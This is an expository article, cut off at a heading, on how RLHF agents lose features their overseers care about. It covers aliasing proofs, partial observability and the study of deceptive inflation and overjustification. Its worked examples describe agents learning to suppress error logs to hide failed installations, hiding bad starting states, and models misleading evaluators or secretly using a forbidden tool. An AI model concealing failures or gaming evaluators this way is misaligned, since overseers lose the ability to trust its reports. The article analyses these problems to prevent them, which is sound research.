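# When an AI agent cannot represent the features its overseers care about

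## Where a human concern can drop out of training

Developers often train AI agents on people's reactions to what the agents do, because a goal such as "be careful with my things" is hard to write in code. An evaluator might compare two answers from a chatbot, show a robot how to load a dishwasher, push its arm aside, give it an order or switch it off. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent until its behaviour fits those reactions. This works only if the agent can represent whatever the evaluator was reacting to. If a person pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop, and nothing in the robot's software represents the laptop, the robot can register the push but can't connect it to the laptop.

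### States, observations and representations

The *state* is everything about a situation that could matter, whether or not anyone sees it. Each person or machine receives only part of it, called an *observation*. A robot might receive camera images and joint angles, a chatbot the text of a conversation, and a person sights and sounds. Engineers use the term *partial observability* when observations leave out or blur part of the state. *Perseus* (2011), a paper on planning under such conditions, attributes the problem to sensors that cover only part of the environment, so that several states can give the same reading, and to sensor noise, which can give different readings of a single state.

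Agents usually work with quantities computed from observations, called *features*. A robot carrying coffee might track the distance between the cup and the nearest laptop, and the height of the cup above the table. An agent's *representation* is the full set of features on which its rewards and choices depend. Engineers can write the features by hand and name each one. A neural network can also learn them, but then the representation is a long list of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking which of them, if any, stand for the laptop.

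### From human judgements to a reward

A *reward function* assigns a score to behaviour, and a *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward function comes from human judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps for language models. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between its answers and fit a *reward model*, which predicts how highly evaluators would rate an answer. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

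The method first succeeded on games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips and asked which was better. Agents could learn most of the tasks from between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback.

To turn choices into a reward, the algorithm needs a theory of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Write $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ for two trajectories, meaning records of behaviour over time, and $r$ for the reward. The probability that a person prefers the first is

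$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\xi_1)}}{e^{\beta r(\xi_1)} + e^{\beta r(\xi_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(\xi_1) - r(\xi_2))}}$$

The number β, the *inverse temperature*, sets how reliably people pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random. If one trajectory is better by one unit of reward, they pick it 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5. Training uses the formula to search for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

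The same rule extends to any number of options, and a person who follows it is *Boltzmann-rational*. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses it to describe very different kinds of feedback with one formula. A demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have shown. A push on a robot's arm is a choice among all the pushes the person could have given. Switching a robot off is a choice between the trajectory in which it stops where it is and the one in which it carries on.

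This is a crude model of human psychology. Christiano and colleagues had to assume that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time, since real people make mistakes even when one clip is far better. The value of β also matters, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating it does particular damage to the inferred reward. Even with a better theory of human choice, demonstrations, comparisons, pushes and the off switch would still affect the agent by changing its estimate of $r$, which is a function of the agent's own representation.

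### Two representations and no guarantee of a match

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) introduce notation for this problem in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*. Let $o_H$ be the history of observations that reaches the human and $o_R$ the history that reaches the robot, both from the same underlying states. The human condenses $o_H$ into a representation of what matters for the task, $\phi_H(o_H)$, and their reward is a function of that representation, $r_H(\phi_H(o_H))$. The robot learns a reward from its own representation, $r_\theta(\phi_R(o_R))$, where $\theta$ is the set of numbers that training adjusts. The human therefore gives feedback based on $\phi_H(o_H)$, but the algorithm interprets it as if it were based on $\phi_R(o_R)$.

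The features a robot represents may not match the ones people care about, and Bobu and colleagues argue that in practice they usually will not. Engineers who list features by hand cannot foresee everything a user might care about. A network that learns its own features needs large and varied data to cover what people attend to. A robot that uses its raw observations instead of features discards nothing, but it must learn what matters from an enormous space of possible inputs, which takes more human data than anyone is likely to collect.

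They score the match between two representations as follows:

$$\psi(\phi_R, \phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{s} \lVert F^\top \phi_R(o_R) - \phi_H(o_H) \rVert^2 \;-\; \lambda \dim(\Phi_R)$$

The first term measures how well a linear map $F$ can reconstruct the human's representation from the robot's, summed over sequences of states $s$. The second subtracts a penalty, weighted by λ, for the number of dimensions in the robot's representation, because unnecessary features give the learner more chances to pick up coincidental patterns. Nobody can compute this score exactly, since $\phi_H$ is in someone's head, but it defines mismatch precisely. A representation scores badly if it lacks something the person uses or includes things the person ignores. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) adds another fault, which is representing a feature at the wrong level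 of abstraction. For example, a robot might track its distance from laptops when its owner worries about all electronics.

### Four places to lose a variable

A variable that matters to people can fail to influence the agent for four different reasons, and each calls for its own remedy.

| Gap | Where the variable stops | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen by the evaluator | It never affects the feedback | Show evaluators more, or model what they could see |
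| Unseen by the agent | It affects the feedback but not the agent's observations | A new sensor, access to records, memory, or a question to a person |
| Unencoded | It is in the agent's observations but not in its representation | A new feature or a retrained encoder |
| Unused | It is in the representation, but the reward or policy gives it no weight | Feedback on cases where the variable decides the answer |

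A reward model that scores medical advice can miss a patient's drug allergy in four ways. In the standard design that Lambert describes, a language model converts the conversation into a list of numbers, its final hidden state, and a small linear layer turns that list into one score. The final hidden state is therefore the representation. If the evaluator doesn't know about the allergy, the preference data contain no trace of it. If the evaluator read about it in a chart that isn't part of the conversation, the data reflect it but the reward model has no access to it. The patient may have mentioned it forty messages earlier, in words that don't affect the final hidden state. Or the hidden state may register it, but the linear layer may give it a weight of zero. In all four cases, advice that ignores the allergy gets the same high score. Collecting more ordinary comparisons reliably fixes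 only the zero weight.

Evaluators miss things for mundane reasons. Christiano and colleagues showed evaluators clips lasting one to two seconds, so nothing that happened before or after a clip could affect how evaluators judged it. The next section covers feedback from such partial views.

The reverse problem is common when a system learns from records of expert behaviour, because the expert often knew things that nobody wrote down. Conventional methods look for a reward under which the recorded actions are the best response to the recorded observations, so they attribute the expert's choices to the wrong considerations. Since no method can in general recover the missing observations, *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a stand-in for them to each trajectory and uses it to estimate how much information the record may lack. The estimate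 helps people who want to reuse the data judge how far to trust them.

Image encoders can fail to encode details that people easily see. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, take their visual input from CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched for pairs of images that CLIP represents almost identically but that a second encoder, trained only on images, represents very differently. The two images might show a dog facing left and a dog facing right, for example. The paper used 150 such pairs to write 300 simple questions, and people answered 95.7% of them correctly. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly, and every model tested except GPT-4V and Gemini, the leading systems of late 2023, scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The dog's direction was visible in the pixels,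 so the encoder had lost it. *un²CLIP* (2025) recovered some of the lost detail by fine-tuning CLIP encoders, which could then distinguish more of these difficult pairs.

A feature can also be present but badly learned, as Bobu and Peng (2022) point out in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*. The agent then needs more data about that feature, and adding a new one would waste the user's time.

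From outside, a variable that a model represents but does not use looks the same as one it lacks, and telling them apart requires examining the model's internals. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested models on pairs of images in which an edit changes the right answer, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. One small model answered 138 of 197 ordinary images correctly but only 6 of the edited ones, mostly because it repeated the familiar count. Yet small classifiers trained to read the count from the model's intermediate layers could often find the true number. Among the failures in which the model gave the familiar answer, the correct count was strongly readable at some intermediate layer in 49.8% of cases, and in 62.5% for a larger version of the model. Training on such edited pairs raised the smaller model's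 accuracy on the analysed cases from 11.6% to 65.2%. The study concerns a model's answers rather than a learned reward, but the problem has the same structure and the same remedy, which is to train on examples where the neglected detail determines what is right.

### Why feedback cannot separate what the representation merges

When a variable is missing from the representation, a short proof shows what the agent can never learn. Suppose two situations give the robot observations $o$ and $o'$, that people judge the situations differently, and that $\phi_R(o) = \phi_R(o')$. This is *aliasing*. Any reward built on the representation has the form $g(\phi_R(o), a)$, where $a$ is the action and $g$ is some function. A function returns equal outputs for equal inputs, so

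$$g(\phi_R(o), a) = g(\phi_R(o'), a) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ and every } a.$$

The same holds for any policy that chooses actions based on $\phi_R$. Feedback helps select $g$, but the equation is true for every $g$ that training could select, no matter how much feedback people give or how careful they are.

When people compare the same action in the two situations, the model's two rewards are equal, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a 50–50 split at any β, even if every evaluator picks the same side every time. The failure also shows up in Bobu and colleagues' score. A map from $\phi_R$ to $\phi_H$ must send the merged point to a single place. The best choice is halfway between the two human representations, which leaves a total squared error of half the squared distance between them.

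People sometimes apply the proof where its two conditions do not hold. First, the representation must be fixed. If training also adjusts the encoder, feedback can in principle teach it to distinguish two situations, but only if their observations differ. Second, the two representations must be equal, not merely close. *Eyes Wide Shut?* selected pairs with a CLIP similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the representations point in exactly the same direction, and a small difference can still carry information. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) found that when they weakened the visual features, the language part of the model could largely make up for it. When representations are close but not equal, the obstacle is therefore the difficulty of learning to use a faint signal, which more data may overcome.

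### The price of a missing variable

The loss can be calculated in an invented example. A robot clears cups from a table, and its camera cannot tell a full cup from an empty one. Tilting a cup makes it easier to carry, which is worth 1 if the cup is empty, but tilting a full cup spills the coffee, which is worth −10. Carrying the cup level is worth 0. One cup in five is full.

A robot that always tilts earns an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 per trip, while one that never tilts earns 0. Tilting at random with probability $p$ earns −1.2$p$, which is no better than never tilting. A robot that could tell the cups apart would tilt only the empty ones and earn 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Without this variable, a robot earns at least 0.8 less per trip, however much feedback the owner gives, and it could do worse if it learned the wrong lesson from the feedback. A sensor for full cups would be worth at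 most 0.8 per trip.

The robot can do better without being certain which cups are full. If $q$ is the probability that a given cup is full, tilting it earns (1 − $q$) − 10$q$ on average, which is positive whenever $q$ is below 1/11, or about 9%. Any evidence that lowers $q$ below 1/11 for some cups therefore helps.

### What memory can recover

Such evidence may come from earlier observations. Suppose half the cups come from a shelf, where 2% are full, and half from a desk, where 38% are full. Overall, one in five cups is still full, and the cups look alike on the table. A robot that remembers where it first saw each cup can tilt the shelf cups, for an average gain of 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78, and carry the desk cups level. Its average gain over all trips is 0.39, nearly half of what it was losing.

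*Perceptual aliasing* means that more than one state produces the same observation. *Learning What to Memorize* (2021) describes memory of past observations, actions or rewards as the way to avoid it. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent looking for a printer without memory. Any fixed rule that maps its current observation to an action takes infinitely many steps on average. Christiano and colleagues defined their reward on single observations, or on the last four in Atari games, and noted that a partially observable setting might need a reward that depends on the whole sequence of observations.

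A long history is unwieldy, so many methods condense it into a *belief*, a probability for each state the agent might be in. The reward of an action is then its average over those states, $r_b(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\, r(s,a)$. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, studied RLHF with rewards defined this way. Two histories can end in the same observation but lead to different beliefs, so a reward defined on beliefs can separate cases that a memoryless one merges. But the agent has to compute its beliefs from a learned model of how the world changes and what its sensors report, and errors in that model carry over into the reward. Zolnouri and Cayci prove a bound on the reward error. One part of it shrinks as people supply more comparisons, while the other depends on the accuracy of the learned model and doesn't shrink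 with more comparisons. In the cup example, a robot that is wrong about how many desk cups are full will keep misjudging them, however often its owner corrects its carrying.

Memory helps only if the robot has observed something that distinguishes full cups from empty ones. If every cup is already on the table when the robot arrives, full and empty cups produce the same history as well as the same image, and the proof applies to histories just as it does to single observations. To tell the cups apart, that robot needs another sensor, such as a scale in its gripper.

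## When evaluators see only part of what happened

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people evaluated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators believed it had a grip and approved. The algorithm then treated their approval as applying to what the hand had actually done.

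Evaluators usually guess at what they can't see, so an agent can earn reward by changing their guesses. If the hidden details had no effect on the feedback, the agent would have no reason to care about them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out the consequences of this guessing mathematically. One of its motivating cases is a chatbot that browses the web, whose users rate its answers without seeing the pages it read.

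### What the algorithm learns from a partial view

In their model the agent observes the full state and the evaluator does not. (The next section takes the reverse case, where the learner lacks something the evaluator knew.) Write $G(\xi)$ for the *return* of a trajectory, which is the total reward along it, and $O(\xi)$ for what the evaluator sees of it. On seeing a record $o$, the evaluator forms a belief $B(\xi \mid o)$, a probability for each trajectory that might have taken place. The theory allows any such probabilities, including foolish ones. The evaluator then values the record at its average return under that belief,

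$$V(o) = \sum_{\xi} B(\xi \mid o)\, G(\xi),$$

and chooses between records by the Boltzmann rule, with $V$ in place of the reward.

Standard RLHF assumes the same rule, but with the returns of the actual trajectories in place of $V$. It works backwards from the odds of each choice to a difference in return, and assigns that difference to what the agent really did. With unlimited comparisons it arrives, up to an added constant, at

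$$G_{\text{obs}}(\xi) = V(O(\xi)),$$

the return that a trajectory appears to have. Call a policy's average true return $J$ and its average apparent return $J_{\text{obs}}$. People want a high $J$, but training maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$.

This derivation requires deterministic observations: a given trajectory must always look the same to the evaluator. Otherwise the recorded choices are averaged over several appearances, and the odds of an average choice can't simply be converted into an average difference in return. Lang and colleagues show that the result also holds without a separate reward model, for direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the policy directly on comparisons.

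### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A trajectory's *overestimation error* is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and its *underestimation error* is the amount by which it looks worse:

$$E^+(\xi) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(\xi) - G(\xi)), \qquad E^-(\xi) = \max(0,\, G(\xi) - G_{\text{obs}}(\xi)).$$

Averaging over the trajectories that a policy $\pi$ produces gives $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$. Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two faults, each relative to a reference policy.

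A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if, compared with the reference policy, it makes evaluators overrate it more (a higher $\bar E^+$) and scores better in training (a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$). The word "deceptive" follows a philosophical definition of deception as systematically producing false beliefs for some purpose other than truth. The mathematics doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive, or even to know that an evaluator exists.

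A policy shows *overjustification* if both its $\bar E^-$ and its $J$ are lower than the reference policy's. Evaluators underestimate it less, but it performs worse. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who meets with an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes and use the remaining time to discuss what to do next, but instead spends the whole hour on last week's work. The advisor ends up better informed, but the research goes worse.

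The main theorem says that whenever RLHF from partial observations goes wrong, it produces deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that observations are deterministic, that some policy $\pi^*$ maximises $J$ but not $J_{\text{obs}}$, and that some policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not $J$. Under these assumptions, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show at least one of the two faults relative to $\pi^*$.

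The proof is short. For any trajectory, $E^+ - E^- = G_{\text{obs}} - G$, because at most one of the errors is above zero. Averaging gives $\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$ for every policy. Write this out for both policies, subtract and rearrange:

$$\big[\bar E^+(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \bar E^+(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\bar E^-(\pi^*) - \bar E^-(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big] = \big[J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big]$$

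Both brackets on the right are positive, since each policy is best by its own standard and the other policy is not. So at least one bracket on the left must be positive too. The policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation if overestimation went up, and of overjustification if underestimation went down.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the same identity as a bound. A worse policy can look best only if the evaluator's net error in its favour grows by at least as much as true value falls. But overestimation alone doesn't show that training went wrong, because Lang and colleagues construct cases in which RLHF picks the truly best policy and evaluators still overrate it.

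### Hiding a failed installation

In their worked example, an agent installs software from a command line. It first installs graphics drivers, worth 1, and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs those drivers. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. Evaluators see only the log. The agent can run the CUDA command normally, in which case the log records success or failure, or it can add a short instruction that discards error messages, in which case the log still shows successes but not failures. Evaluators dislike hidden failures, so each one subtracts a further $r$, which is 1 in the figures below.

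Suppose the log shows that the agent installed the drivers and doesn't mention CUDA. Either the agent stopped there, for a return of 1, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error, for a return of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. If the evaluator assigns probability $p_{\text{hide}}$ to the agent having hidden an error, the expected return for the silent log is $1 - 6p_{\text{hide}}$. A log with an honest error message has a return of 1 − 5 = −4. The silent log therefore scores higher whenever $p_{\text{hide}}$ is below 5/6, or about 83%, so an evaluator who is 75% sure that the agent hid an error still rewards hiding it.

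For a general penalty $r$, the threshold is $5/(5+r)$. If evaluators don't mind concealment in itself ($r = 0$), only certainty removes the incentive. If they hate it ($r = 20$), a suspicion above 20% is enough.

The next table gives the value of each policy when the CUDA install succeeds half the time and when it succeeds one time in ten.

| Chance of success | What the agent does after the drivers | True value | Apparent value, $p_{\text{hide}}$ = 0.5 | Apparent value, $p_{\text{hide}}$ = 0.9 |
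|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Tries CUDA, logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Tries CUDA, hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Tries CUDA, logs errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Tries CUDA, hides errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

If installing CUDA is as likely to succeed as to fail, the agent should try it and log any errors. An evaluator with 50% suspicion instead teaches the agent to hide errors. This is deceptive inflation, because hiding errors is worth 3 but looks worth 4.5 to the evaluator. At 90% suspicion, logging errors scores higher than hiding them.

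When CUDA will probably fail, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but the evaluator's suspicion doesn't help it learn this. A 90% suspicious evaluator takes a silent log as a sign of a cover-up, so stopping looks very bad. To make the log show an error, the agent learns to overjustify by attempting an installation that will almost certainly fail. No value of $p_{\text{hide}}$ leads RLHF to the right policy in this case. Trying CUDA with errors hidden produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success, so it always looks better than stopping.

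### Paying to show success

A second example reverses the logging. The agent has installed Python and may go on to install NumPy, a numerical library. By default, the log records only errors, not successful installations. A "verbose" setting records successes too, but fills the log with output that evaluators would rather not read. Relative to stopping after Python, a successful installation is worth 5 with the default setting and 4 with the verbose one, and a failed installation is worth −1.

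If NumPy installs half the time, the quiet attempt is truly worth 2, the verbose attempt 1.5 and stopping 0. But a log that doesn't mention NumPy could come from a quiet success or from no attempt. If evaluators who see such a log assign probability $p_{\text{default}}$ to a quiet success, stopping looks worth $5p_{\text{default}}$ to them. A quiet attempt produces the same log half the time and an error message the other half, so it always looks worse than stopping.

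RLHF therefore never selects the best policy here. When evaluators are more trusting ($p_{\text{default}}$ above 0.3), the agent stops after Python and gets credit for an installation it never attempted, which is deceptive inflation. When they are less trusting ($p_{\text{default}}$ below 0.3), the agent switches to verbose logging to prove that it did the work and loses an average of 0.5 in true value, which is overjustification.

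Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by simulation. They varied the penalty and the evaluator's belief, fitted reward models to the choices of an artificial evaluator, and computed the best policy for each model. In the CUDA example, the agent's behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, its behaviour matched the formula in all but four of the settings they tried.

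An agent can also learn to hide problems it didn't cause. In another of the paper's examples, the agent sometimes starts in a bad state that the evaluator can't distinguish from a harmless one. It could earn extra reward by taking a route that reveals where it started. If the bad state is bad enough, an agent trained with RLHF learns to give up that reward and take a route that leaves the evaluator unsure.

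### Could a better evaluator avoid this?

One objection is that these evaluators are naive, since a sensible person would eventually work out what a silent log means if the agent always hid its errors. Lang and colleagues prove that this is right in the ideal case. If the evaluator knows the agent's policy exactly, knows how the environment behaves and updates beliefs perfectly, then $J_{\text{obs}} = J$ and the agent has nothing to exploit. In the CUDA example with even odds, such an evaluator facing an error-hiding agent would read every silent log as a failure worth −5. The evaluator would then value the policy at 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 5 = 3, which is its true value and less than the 3.5 for honest logging.

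Nobody can evaluate a modern AI system like this. Its policy is a neural network with billions of parameters, and training keeps changing it while people give feedback. Lang and colleagues also point out that an evaluator who could do this wouldn't need to observe anything, because the evaluator could calculate the policy's average return directly. In practice, evaluators have a rough suspicion based on experience, like the values of $p_{\text{hide}}$ in the table, which helps in some situations and harms in others.

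Evaluators can't always solve the problem by voting strategically either. Suppose an agent has three actions, and the first two usually look identical to evaluators. The first is the best, but it occasionally produces the outcome of the third, which looks different. If evaluators favour the shared appearance, the agent takes the second action, because it always produces that appearance. If they favour the other appearance, the agent takes the third. No pattern of choices between the two appearances leads the agent to the best action.

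### Experiments with people and language models

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that real evaluators misjudged a language model's answers more often after RLHF. When the model learned from a task-specific reward, people's error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on question answering and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming. With a general-purpose reward model, their error rate on question answering rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. Much of the change came from people accepting wrong outputs as right, and approval rose without a matching gain in correctness.

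These people could read the whole answer, but they had limited time or expertise, so they couldn't see whether it was correct. In the same study, models trained on a more accurate reward misled people far less often when their answers were wrong, which supports blaming the reward rather than optimisation itself.

Li and colleagues ran a cleaner test of hidden actions, although they used automatic scoring instead of human evaluators. They gave three small language models questions to answer and a forbidden tool that could access the correct answers, and rewarded them for the visible outcome. After training, the models' use of the forbidden tool rose from under 1% of cases to 99.7–100%, and the share of questions they answered correctly without it fell from 16–33% to zero.

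The models seldom hid their use of the tool, however, passing off its output as ordinary search results in only 5% to 15% of cases. They had little to gain by hiding it, because the reward didn't depend on which tool they used. The paper's other tasks also give weaker support to its claim that training pushes deception towards 100%. In a role-playing task, where the agent had a misaligned goal or a past mistake to confess, deception rose from 88% to 93% for one model, but fell from 81% to 77% for another and from 69% to 31% for the third. In a shopping task, the models already used restricted tools more than once per episode, on average, before training.

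Evaluators can also see everything that has happened and still be wrong about what comes next. *RLHS* (2025) treats this as a separate problem, because the harm appears when a user acts on the AI's advice after the conversation ends. A complete log would have prevented every mistake in the CUDA example, but it can't show harm that hasn't happened yet.

### What feedback leaves open when the belief is known

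The problem arises partly because the algorithm wrongly assumes that evaluators see everything. Suppose instead that developers know $B$ and build it into the algorithm, which then explains each choice by what the evaluator believed. Developers can then learn $V(o)$, the believed value of each record, from feedback, up to a constant. Whether this is enough to recover the true return depends on which situations look alike to evaluators.

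A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose evaluators who see that log think the two cases equally likely. If we add 10 to the true reward for success with errors suppressed and subtract 10 for success with normal logging, the average reward they expect from that log stays the same. Evaluators with this altered reward would therefore make the same choices, and no algorithm can tell from those choices which reward they have. An agent that maximised the altered reward would suppress errors every time.

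In symbols, treat $B$ as a matrix that turns a list of returns, one for each trajectory, into a list of believed values, one for each record. Its *kernel*, $\ker B$, contains every change to the returns that leaves all believed values as they were. Not every change is possible, because a return has to be a sum of rewards for individual states. Let $\Gamma$ be the matrix that adds up those rewards along each trajectory, and let $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$, its *image*, be the set of returns that can arise this way. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function $\tilde G$ fits the feedback perfectly if and only if

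$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma,$$

where $c$ is a constant. They call $\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$ the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, feedback determines the return as fully as anyone needs, since adding a constant never changes which policy is best.

The NumPy example has no ambiguity, even though evaluators can't tell a quiet success from no attempt. The value of installing Python and then stopping follows from three trajectories that they can identify. It equals the return when Python installs and NumPy visibly fails, minus the return when NumPy visibly fails without Python, plus the return of doing nothing, because everything else cancels. Once that is known, evaluators' believed value for the silent log determines the value of a quiet success.

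Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four simulated settings, two for each example, where standard RLHF had picked a suboptimal policy. Modelling the evaluator's belief led to the best policy in three of them.

| Example | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief | Standard RLHF | With the belief modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | $p_{\text{hide}}$ = 0.5 | Hides errors | Hides errors |
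| CUDA | 10% | $p_{\text{hide}}$ = 0.9 | Tries, logs errors | Stops (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | $p_{\text{default}}$ = 0.9 | Stops | Tries quietly (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | $p_{\text{default}}$ = 0.1 | Tries verbosely | Tries quietly (best) |

The failure in the top row comes from the ambiguity about successful CUDA installations. The learned reward fit every choice, but it split the value of success between normal and error-hiding commands in a way that favoured hiding. The other CUDA setting has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success to luck. The real support for the method therefore comes from the two NumPy settings, where the theory guarantees the result. The artificial evaluator also followed the model perfectly, and the algorithm was given the evaluator's exact beliefs.

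Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the modelled belief $B$ causes at most a proportionate error in the inferred return. This guarantee does not hold when there is ambiguity, and they give an example in which a return function that fits the feedback perfectly leads to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF would have found. Where developers have the resources, a simpler approach is to let evaluators inspect everything in a sample of cases and combine those judgements with quicker ones based on partial views.

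### Modelling beliefs about features

People reading a log don't assign a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced it. Li and colleagues raise the related objection that developers would have to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't carry over to open-ended language tasks. Lang and Forré replace beliefs about trajectories with beliefs about features. In their model, a trajectory's return is the sum of its features' strengths, each multiplied by how much the person values that feature. The person's feedback is the same sum, but with the strengths they believe are present. The model also covers people who see everything but misunderstand it, such as a reader who can't tell whether a proof is correct.

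One of their examples concerns security holes in code. An evaluator rates several pieces of code, one of which is valid but contains a vulnerability that the evaluator misses. If that is the only vulnerable piece, the ratings don't show how much the evaluator minds vulnerabilities, and an algorithm could conclude that they are good without contradicting the feedback. Suppose the evaluator also rates a second valid piece and notices its vulnerability. This piece gets −3, while the one with the missed vulnerability gets 2. An algorithm given the evaluator's beliefs about each piece can subtract 2 from −3 and find that a vulnerability is worth −5. It can then mark down the code that the evaluator overrated.

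The evaluator still makes the same mistake, but the mistake no longer corrupts the reward. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when it leaves no ambiguity about the return. In practice, completeness requires evaluators to recognise each kind of problem at least some of the time. If they never notice some kind of vulnerability, modelling their beliefs can't reveal what they would think of it.

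The harder problem is that developers don't know which features people use, let alone what people believe about them. Lang and Forré answer that the developers' belief model doesn't have to match the true one. It *covers* the true model if, for every set of values the true model allows, it allows some set of values that produces the same returns and the same feedback. They prove that if a covering model is also complete, any values in it that reproduce the feedback give the true return. The developers' features can be finer than the evaluator's, or organised differently.

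A broader model that covers the true one has at least as much ambiguity, and can have more. In the paper's example, a hand and a button sit on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator views the grid from below, so can't tell up from down, and cares only about where the hand is relative to the button. A developer could describe all sixteen arrangements separately. This covers the evaluator's view but leaves the reward ambiguous, because raising the value of pressing in one arrangement and lowering it in the mirror image changes nothing the evaluator can see. If the developer requires mirrored and rotated arrangements to have equal rewards, the ambiguity disappears.

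For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré suggest using a large AI model's internal activations as the features. Developers would run the model on what the evaluator saw and fit a linear reward on its activations to predict the evaluator's feedback. They would then run the model on the complete record and apply the same reward to the new activations. The simplest version is ordinary RLHF, except that during training the reward model reads only what the evaluators read. If the reward model has learned that people dislike failed installations, from cases where the errors were visible, it could then recognise a hidden failure when it reads the full record.

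Lang and Forré haven't tested the proposal. It requires the model's activations to contain the concepts that people care about in a form that a linear reward can use, which a later section discusses. It also requires the model to miss what the evaluator misses when given the same log. That is plausible if the information is absent from the log. But if the evidence is there and people overlook it, a more capable model will detect it, and its activations will no longer match their beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it, but they call this the most speculative part of the plan.

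## When a reward model lacks an input the evaluators used

Evaluators' choices can depend on a variable that the reward model doesn't receive, such as an allergy noted in a patient's chart but not in the conversation. Training still fits a reward to those choices. The fitted reward averages over the missing variable unless something in the conversation correlates with it, in which case training attributes the variable's effect to that correlate.

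### Averaging over a hidden cause

In a hypothetical example, answer A recommends a strong painkiller and answer B a mild one. For 60% of patients, A is better by 3 units of reward. The other 40% have kidney disease, and for them A is worse by 10. Evaluators can tell which patients have kidney disease from their charts, but the chatbot sees only the conversations, which all look alike. A's average advantage is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2, so the chatbot should always give answer B.

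Suppose evaluators follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, and write $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. They choose A 95% of the time for patients without kidney disease and almost never for the others. Overall, the share of choices that go to A is

$$0.6\,\sigma(3) + 0.4\,\sigma(-10) \approx 0.57.$$

The reward model can fit this share only with a single difference in reward, which is ln(0.57/0.43) ≈ 0.29. The fitted reward is higher for A, so a chatbot trained on it will recommend the strong painkiller to everyone. Further comparisons only make the estimate of 0.29 more precise.

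The error arises because a choice shows which answer the evaluator picked but not how much better it was. When a patient has kidney disease, these evaluators pick B almost every time, and they would do the same if A were worse by 100. Less reliable evaluators reveal more about the size of the difference, because they pick the worse answer more often when the difference is small. The next table shows what an algorithm that knows β would learn.

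| β | Share choosing A | Fitted advantage of A (true average −2.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | −1.9 |
| 0.5 | 49% | −0.05 |
| 1 | 57% | 0.29 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.08 |

The learned ranking goes from right to wrong at a β of about 0.53. Numerical ratings would avoid the problem if people could give them consistently, because the rating differences would average −2.2.

### Comparisons count like votes

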